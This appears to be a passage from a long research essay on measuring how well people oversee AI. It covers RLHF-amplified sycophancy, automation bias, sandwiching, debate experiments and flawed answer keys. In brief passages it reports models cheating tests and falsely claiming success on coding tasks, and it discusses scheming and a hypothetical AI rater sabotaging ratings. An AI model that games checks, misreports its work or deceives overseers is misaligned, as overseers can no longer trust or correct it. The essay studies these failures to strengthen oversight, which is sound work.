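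There are also theoretical reasons to expect training to magnify a small bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, a model becomes more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average learned reward than answers that don't.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that answers differ only in whether they endorse a user's mistaken belief, and that raters prefer the endorsing answer with probability *q*. Under the usual model of preferences,

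$$\text{odds of endorsing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here β measures the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. If the model initially endorses the belief 30% of the time, raters prefer the endorsing answer just 55% of the time, and β is 10, the trained model endorses the belief 76% of the time. An evaluator could easily overlook a 55% preference in a small sample of ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, but developers must first recognise the bias.

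*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in practice. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, and the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked, including vague "weasel words" and unverified claims.

### Research that is hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, extend this concern to AI systems that do safety research. They call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a body of research proves. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If each paper independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption,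 that chance could be 20%. A reviewer who misses the shared assumption will be far too confident, even if they check every paper carefully.

The argument starts from two premises supported by evidence. The first is that experts can be wrong together for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. The second is that AI systems make serious errors on difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures do not show that reviewers miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many are still relatively easy to catch.

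Their further claim, that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, rests mostly on reasoning. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers don't look. This holds if reviewers have stable blind spots, and the reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did miss more errors. But the finished research need not contain more errors. Training could remove the visible errors without changing the number of hidden ones, which would make the research better overall even though its remaining errors were harder to find.

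Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that a person would not make. In their hypothetical example, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Strange mistakes might sometimes be easier to spot, though, because they look out of place.

Another step in the argument is that AI researchers may repeat one another's mistakes because they share training data and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The panel of nine AI judges partly supports this, since it was worth only about two independent judges. But showing that AI research is more correlated than human research would require a comparable figure for human researchers, who also share assumptions and methods.

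The remaining two reasons concern future AI systems, which may produce more research than people can review carefully and may make some arguments that people cannot follow. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the resulting errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

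### When a person can be wrong

To identify an overseer's mistake, an evaluator needs a correct answer to compare it against. For questions about human values, it is less clear what that answer is. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on oversight at Google DeepMind, described people as "definitionally accurate" about human values. In the comments under a forum post about their work, a critic named Charlie replied that this is convenient for easy questions but fails on hard ones, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection.

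Bridgers, replying for the group, accepted that people can misjudge their own values when they are rushed, poorly informed or badly motivated. The group claimed that people are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to draw out. If no human would endorse an action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action does not accord with human values. Better conditions might include having time to deliberate, involving people from varied cultures, and using AI to help work out the consequences of what people have said.

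Charlie doubted that better conditions would solve the problem. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument. Some may also regard their snap judgements as part of who they are. Charlie preferred that AI systems learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency. A sufficiently capable system could predict a committee's decision without the committee having to meet.

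The group asked how anyone would know the prediction was right. This is a strong reply, because checking a prediction of the committee's decision requires judgements from real people, at least at first. But it doesn't answer Charlie's point about framing, since the real committee's decision might also depend on the order in which it heard the arguments.

Many questions that overseers face have factual answers, so it is clear what would count as a mistake even when nobody can check the answer yet. An overseer is wrong to call a function safe if it opens a forbidden file, or to accept a quotation that the source does not contain. Whether a model is scheming is also a question of fact, so people can be wrong about it even though they lack clear criteria for weighing the evidence.

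People can also be wrong by their own standards. Suppose a rater wants accurate answers but prefers a long one that contains an invented statistic. If the rater would change the rating after learning that the statistic was invented, the first rating was a mistake. An evaluator can look for such mistakes by giving raters more time and information and asking them again. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* similarly treats unreliable ratings as ones that may differ from the rater's true preferences.

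When a person answers a question differently depending on how it is framed, and stands by both answers after reflection, it is unclear what it would mean for either answer to be wrong. For example, someone might want a doctor to be blunt when the question is about honesty and gentle when it is about kindness. If an assistant moves this person from one answer to the other, an evaluator has no basis for counting the change as a correction.

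## How the assistant changes the overseer's mistakes

On a question of fact, an evaluator can tell whether an assistant moved someone towards the right answer or away from it. Most assistants do both, helping overseers spot flaws they would have missed alone but also leading them to abandon correct judgements. Overall accuracy combines the two effects, so it can rise while people become worse at noticing the assistant's own errors.

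### Too much trust and too little

Suppose a critic finds nothing wrong with the function that should open only files in "/safedir", and a reviewer who doubted the "starts with" check drops those doubts as a result. The reviewer's mistake is over-reliance. Ana made the opposite mistake, under-reliance, when she overruled a correct warning about the same function.

Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice (for example, reporting a bug that a critic invented), from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Evaluators can easily overlook errors of omission because a critic that finds nothing makes no wrong comment for them to notice.

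The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people also reject good advice, often because a system has raised too many false alarms. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, so it may understate automation bias.

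Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief, can make over-reliance worse. An overseer who starts out thinking the AI is probably right may notice the evidence for its answer and overlook the evidence against it.

### A procedure for measuring reliance

To measure reliance, an evaluator needs an answer key and two verdicts from each overseer, one before they see the assistant's output and one after. The evaluator then separates the items the assistant got right from those it got wrong.

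Suppose overseers judge 1,000 answers as sound or flawed, and the assistant's own verdict is right on 800 of them.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Overseers right before help | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 168 | 4 | 172 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8 | 54 | 62 |
| Overseers right after help | 720 | 70 | 790 |

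With the assistant, the overseers' overall accuracy rises from 68% to 79%. But of the 200 answers that the assistant got wrong, they judge only 70 correctly, compared with 120 when they work alone.

The table also gives rates for both kinds of mistake. The assistant correctly contradicted the overseers' first verdict on 240 answers, and they kept their verdict on 72 of those, an under-reliance rate of 30%. It wrongly contradicted them on 120, and they switched on 54, an over-reliance rate of 45%. They could partly tell good advice from bad, since they switched more often when the assistant was right (70%) than when it was wrong (45%). Even so, they would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict the assistant gave.

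Whether help pays depends on how often the assistant is right. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *g* is the overseers' gain in accuracy on items it gets right, and *l* is their loss on items it gets wrong, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

Here *g* is 20 points and *l* is 25 points, so the change is 16 − 5 = 11 points. If the overseers behaved the same way on harder answers, the benefit would disappear once the assistant's accuracy fell to about 56%, and below that the help would do harm. A test of mostly easy items can therefore fail to reveal a serious weakness.

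In this procedure, people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any help, so the evaluator should also have a group who judge everything twice unaided. Asking for a first verdict can also change behaviour. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it, so the test may find less over-reliance than there would be in everyday use. Giving help to one group and none to another avoids this problem, but then the evaluator sees only the net effect and not who changed their mind.

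*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the before-and-after method with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Their estimates improved overall, but they replaced correct assessments with wrong ones after inaccurate AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. No expert judged the images twice without help, so some reversals might have happened even without the AI's advice.

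For numerical answers, including an overseer's stated probability that an answer is flawed, researchers measure how far people move towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30% of the way, although moving halfway towards independent advice is generally sensible. A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, so the evaluator still has to check whether people give more weight to good advice than to bad.

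### What to compare assisted overseers with

Most experiments compare assisted people with unaided people. That comparison is useful to someone who would otherwise work alone, but it leaves out how accurate the assistant is on its own. In the earlier 1,000-answer example, assistant X's own verdicts were 97.2% correct, and the human reviewers' were 91.5% correct. If X's help raised the reviewers to 95%, the evaluator would still get better verdicts by using X alone.

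The evaluator should also work out the score for plain deference, in which the overseer always accepts the AI's output. If the assistant gives a verdict on every item, plain deference to it scores the same as the AI alone. With a critic, the overseer could instead defer to the model under review by accepting all its answers. In the 1,000-answer example, this would be right 90% of the time, since only 100 answers were flawed. An assisted reviewer who scores 89% has therefore added nothing to overall accuracy, even if the same reviewer scores much lower unaided.

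Whether human-AI teams appear to perform well depends on what they are compared with. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. Teams tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

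Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included a score for the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the person had added anything. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

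One reason for the shortfall may be that people in these experiments seldom learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten had any condition in which people learned the right answer after each item. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, teams did 0.3 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Real overseers rarely get this kind of feedback, because oversight is needed mainly when nobody already has the right answers.

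Developers may have good reasons to keep a person involved even when the AI alone scores higher. Jain and colleagues point out that a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Evaluators worried about sabotage should focus on how often people notice when the assistant is wrong, and should be reluctant to accept a lower rate in return for a few points of overall accuracy.

### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

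*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared assisted people with plain deference in two experiments. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and people without special knowledge could barely answer them.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, each answered four questions. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before their conversation.

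| | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| People who did not read arguments for both answers | 69% |
| People who read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone, or plain deference to it | 75% |

The conversations helped participants a great deal, but they would have done better by copying the model's first answer. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, which, given their overall accuracy, means they were right on about 82% of those it had got right. They therefore lost more correct answers than the 72 they gained. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model happened to give the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them, which may not work with a model whose mistakes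 are consistent.

People who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Across all questions, though, the researchers found no significant benefit.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, participants stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave their final probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (its accuracy was again 75%). Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

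The list did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. After about 16 hours of research per person, both groups did about as well as they would have by simply deferring.

On average, the research made people more confident in the correct answer. But it also made them more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. This happened even in the later part of the experiment, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The list of research questions made the results slightly worse, because people who had it gained less confidence in the model's right answers than people without it, and just as much in its wrong ones.

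*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version of the work, quotes a participant who found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong medical answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search was unlikely to turn one up. Experts who looked at the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

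Someone who weighed the evidence correctly could still become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but over many wrong answers their confidence should tend to fall. That makes confirmation bias a plausible explanation. Alternatively, online sources may mislead non-experts on these twelve questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a large group who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer. The experiment had only ten such people, and the researchers did not assign them at random. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, and two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers.

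Recchia and colleagues recommend that tests of oversight methods include a group of judges who see only the model's chosen answer and its argument, a setup called open consultancy. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a more elaborate method had beaten it. Their own experiments tried only two simple methods. They also suspect that expert judges might show less bias.

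### Helping people only where the AI is unsure

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study had more success, because people judged only the items on which they were better than the AI. Jain and colleagues first had 475 people from Prolific rate the 1,918 sentences without help. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the five or six ratings for each sentence was right 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%).

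The AI judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. It checked each sentence up to 50 times and took the most common verdict, and the share of attempts that agreed with it served as a measure of confidence. That share was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, of which the AI got 60.5% right and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

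The researchers then tried nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and also included an unaided group. The results for single ratings on the 280 difficult sentences were as follows.

| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

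(The 45% is an estimate worked out from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were about 15 points more accurate when it was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. On sentences where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, these effects nearly cancelled out. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw a verdict with a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. Search results alone, or two opposing AI arguments, made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong, perhaps because people ignored them. Offering to double people's pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts.

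Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong, probably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The evidence for this advantage is moderate. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but with nine forms of help, a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

In a larger round with 264 people, the majority verdict of those who saw quotations was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave the study's best result, 91.3%.

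Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because the lower figure used ratings from the first round and the later round was open to people who had already taken part. In a final round, single unaided ratings were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining unaided majority verdicts with the AI's now gave 90.3%, and quotations raised this only to 90.5%. The full output, including confidence scores, now lowered the accuracy of single ratings on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An evaluator who tests an assistant on beginners therefore can't assume it will help the same people a few months later.

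Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best results on these sentences, so the combined scores may be slightly too high. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the rule for human review on one set of cases and testing it on another. It applies this method to AI systems that audit patient records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. The amount of human review needed can depend as much on how well an AI's confidence identifies its mistakes as on how many mistakes it makes.

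### Labels behind the fact-checking scores

All the fact-checking scores depend on the study's "golden" labels. Each label was the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking, who came from a different pool than the participants. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought needed no assessment. They reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate, but do not report how often the three raters agreed.

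These labels are used as the answer key, but they can be wrong. If each trained rater were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would mislabel 2.8% of the sentences, or about 54. The AI disagreed with the labels on about 236 sentences. If it was right on those 54, almost a quarter of its apparent errors would be errors in the labels.

Wrong labels would probably be most common among the difficult sentences, where they could distort the measurement of reliance. If the AI correctly called a sentence inaccurate but the label said "accurate", anyone the AI persuaded would count as over-relying on it. This would make forms of help that display the AI's verdict look worse than they are. If the AI made the same errors as the trained raters, its score would be too high. This is a real possibility because the AI learned from examples written by other trained fact-checkers.

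### Why assisted verdicts cannot be the reference

An assistant can score too well when it is evaluated against labels that people made with its help. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotations from community discussions by theme, and showed some of them suggestions from one of two language models, GPT-4 or Llama. People adopted many of the suggestions. They worked no faster, but most groups felt more confident in their answers. The models scored significantly better against labels made with suggestions than against unaided labels, although the models' own answers had not changed.

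Several labels could be reasonable for the same quotation, so the assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The trouble is that the score would rise either way. If the assistant and the overseers originally agree on a share *A* of the items, and the overseers give way on a share *c* of their disagreements, then

$$\text{agreement after help} = A + c\,(1 - A)$$

Suppose the reviewers in the 1,000-answer example adopt the assistant's judgement in half of the cases where they disagree with it. Assistant X's agreement with them rises from 89.7% to 94.8%, and the accuracy of their labels rises from 91.5% to 94.4%, because X is usually right when they disagree. If the reviewers defer equally often to an assistant that tosses a coin for each answer, its agreement with them rises from 50% to 75%, but the accuracy of their labels falls from 91.5% to 71%. An evaluator who measured only agreement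 would see an improvement in both cases, and a larger one for the coin-tossing assistant.

The evaluator can prevent this by taking the reference labels from people who have not seen the assistant's output. The overseers' own first verdicts meet that condition, but using them as reference labels would make an overseer who accepted a correct warning appear to have become less accurate.

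## Testing on questions whose answers are known independently

An evaluator can avoid relying on the overseers' verdicts by choosing questions whose answers can be established independently. A computer may be able to check the answer, an expert may know it, or it may be in a document the overseers cannot see. The evaluator can then check the overseers' verdicts against known answers, even though the overseers themselves are uncertain.

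### Answers that a machine can check

The simplest way to get an answer key is to run a program. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 650 programming problems built this way. Half came with a correct human solution and half with a solution to which GPT-4 had added a subtle bug. The researchers kept a faulty program only if the problem's own test cases exposed the bug.

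People still had to settle some of the labels. Two programmers reviewed each program, and on 32 problems they disagreed with each other or with the original label, so a university lecturer in computer science made the final decision. The researchers dropped two more problems because the output depended on which Python interpreter ran the code. A failed test proves that a program is faulty, but a program that passes every test may still fail on a case nobody tried. A critic that spots such a fault will seem to have raised a false alarm.

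Answers checked by a machine can also depend on a disputed rule. Another part of *FindTheFlaws* has 48 questions about which of two sentences is grammatical in Lojban, an invented language. A parser, a program that checks grammar, had approved one sentence in each pair. One expert objected to 18 of the questions, arguing that neither sentence was grammatical. A second expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the rule and that the official answers were clearly better than the alternatives.

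The evaluator can't let the overseers run the tests used to check the code, because they would then hardly need an assistant. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge code by reading it and trying a few cases of their own.

### Experts above, overseers below

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a design called sandwiching for fuzzy tasks, which no program can score. The evaluator picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the more capable group supplies the standard for judging that work. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model, and doctors would then assess it.

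The experts must stay out of the experiment until the end. If the overseers or the model could learn from the doctors' answers, the result would show only that expert labels are useful, and nobody could provide such labels for a model that surpassed every expert. In the comments on the proposal, Cotra agreed with a commenter that training should use no expert data.

The same commenter doubted that sandwiching would be easy to solve. A business owner who hires a lawyer knows what the contract should achieve but relies on the lawyer, who understands the business less well, to write it. People have faced this difficulty for centuries, and an owner who also knows contract law still usually gets a better contract. Another commenter suggested a simple way to create the less capable group, which is to give people who could do the task too little time or withhold some of the facts.

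An evaluator can express the result as the share of the gap between overseers and experts that the assistant closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{assisted accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}$$

### The first trial

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first trial of sandwiching, run at Anthropic. To simplify the design, the researchers used questions with published answers instead of recruiting experts, and let people talk to the model but not retrain it.

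One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The other used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues later used, and gave participants at most five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with help from a chat model and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
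|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, best of several methods | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individuals closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the expert score on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY, although the expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. They also scored higher than either they or the model did alone, unlike most of the human-AI teams in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues.

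The trial was small, and the table leaves out one person from each task. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so they did not belong in the less capable group. Excluding them was consistent with the design, but they were also the people the model was least likely to help.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

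### How the participants beat the model

Bowman and colleagues reported that participants cross-examined the model, for instance by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation between questions. This suggested they had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data as part of their work on confirmation bias and found that longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Hard questions probably caused both the long conversations and the wrong answers, so the pattern does not show that talking to the model reduced accuracy. But it fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and otherwise defer to the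 model.

A rough calculation shows that deferring to the model on questions people couldn't answer could explain the whole MMLU result. If people either know an answer for certain or guess among the four options, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly, without examples or a chance to reason first. If people deferred to those answers on the questions they didn't know, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, because people often have partial knowledge and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Even so, people could have reached this score without any skill at judging the model's answers.

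The strategy stops working as models improve. If people think they know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and are right on a share *c* of those, and the model is right on a share *m* of all questions, then

$$\text{gain over the model alone} = k\,(c - m)$$

With *k* at 43% and *c* at 95%, the gain is 16 points when the model is 57% accurate and about 6 points when it is 80% accurate. The gain disappears when the model is 95% accurate, and above that people lose accuracy by overruling it. The strategy also catches none of the model's mistakes on questions that people can't answer themselves, which is where oversight is most needed. That fits the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, in which people knew few of the answers and did no better than the model.

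On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. Participants used the model as a search tool, asking for a quotation that contained the answer and then finding it in the story. This may hold up better with stronger models, since people can check that a quotation is genuine however capable the model is. Jain and colleagues also found that quotations helped people without making them over-rely on the AI.

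### Text withheld from the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used QuALITY stories but hid the text from the judges. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. When a debater quoted the story, software marked the quotation as verified if it matched the text.

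The answer key in this design is unusually trustworthy because the researchers kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

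The adviser was a weak baseline because the researchers told it to argue for the wrong answer on half the questions, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored 50%. Real models usually argue for the answer they rate as most likely, so deferring to them works better. Recchia and colleagues describe later research by Kenton and colleagues that used AI judges instead of people and let the adviser choose its own side. In that research, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, although it helped when the model being judged was wrong.

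Khan and colleagues also point out that their debaters knew more than the judges but did not necessarily reason better. Future models may have both advantages. The result also depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. Many fields have no single text to quote from.

### Finding the actual flaw

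In all these experiments, the score depends on whether the final verdict is right, but a critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It may call a proof flawed because of a sound step and miss the real mistake. An overseer who checks the criticism will find nothing wrong with that step and may then accept the flawed proof.

The *FindTheFlaws* datasets let evaluators test for this. Each contains long solutions to difficult problems. Notes written by experts or checked by the researchers describe what is wrong with the flawed solutions and often where. The medical solutions in Adversarial MedQA contain GPT-4's own mistakes. For GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to science questions, and specialists, most with doctorates, rewrote or edited 165 of the 198 to make the errors harder to notice. For CELS, which covers law, Lojban and surgery, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote arguments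 for opposing answers, and at least two specialists examined each sentence.

The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (2026) reports how well models from 2024 and 2025 could judge whether a solution (or, for CELS, a sentence) was sound, and how well they could describe the flaw if there was one. The table scores the judgements by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision and sensitivity, calculated here for recognising sound solutions.

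| Dataset | Subject | Usable samples | Best model's verdicts (F1) | Flaws named by best model | Flaws named by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | 382 | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, finance | 190 | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Python650, arguments about programs | Programming | 1,266 | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
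| CELS Law | US contract and evidence law | 40 | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Lojban | Grammar | 120 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | Surgery | 212 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Verdicts and flaw identification are scored on different scales, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how often a model reached the right verdict by luck. Comparing models is more informative. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the flaws, a difference that a test of verdicts alone would have missed.

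The flaw itself is also harder to guess. If half of a set of ten-step solutions are flawed, a critic that tosses a coin will judge half of them correctly. If it must also pick the faulty step at random, it will find only 5% of the flaws.

Bad reasons for correct verdicts are common. In the programming set, experts found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that GPT-4 had written for the correct verdict. When asked what was wrong with a sample of these flawed arguments, the best model found the recorded problem only 40% of the time, and human experts found it 26% of the time.

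Those low human scores also reveal a weakness in the method. Experts may describe the same error differently or find different real errors in one solution, and a critic gets no credit for reporting a real flaw that is missing from the notes. For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked for the first error. It named the same error as the experts only 79% of the time, so the best critic's 69% may be closer to the practical limit than it looks. In CELS Surgery, a fifth of the sentences drew an objection from only one of the two specialists, and the researchers excluded these as ambiguous. An AI model also decided whether each description matched the expert's, which is another possible source of error.

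An evaluator should therefore report both scores, and have people read a sample of the descriptions that did not match.

### Errors in the answer key

Published answer keys also contain mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, others have several correct answers or none, and some are too unclear to answer, such as one that refers to "equation 16" without supplying it. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a problem, and about a third of the 100 had the wrong answer marked as correct.

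Gema and colleagues released the rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux. Ten leading models had scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but scored between 86% and 93% on the virology questions without errors. One version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to joint first. However, the corrected set is too small to show which model is best at virology, since only 43 questions remained and the best and worst of the ten models differed by three answers.

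In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the published answers during training. An assistant that has memorised an answer key is marked correct even where the key is wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test, has similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026) verified 668 questions as correct at one stage and repaired faulty ones. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, though some of that gain may come from clearer wording rather than corrected answers. Errors in the exam were also strongly associated with the models' confidence, which could help evaluators decide which questions to recheck.

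Small error rates matter most for very good assistants. Suppose a key is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and an assistant is truly right on 97%. With independent errors, the agreement formula gives

$$\text{measured accuracy} = 0.97 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.05 = 92.3\%$$

The assistant appears to make 7.7 errors per 100 answers but actually makes 3, and 63% of its apparent errors are errors in the answer key. A version that was actually 99% accurate would make a third as many errors, but its apparent errors would fall by less than a quarter, to 5.9 per 100 answers.

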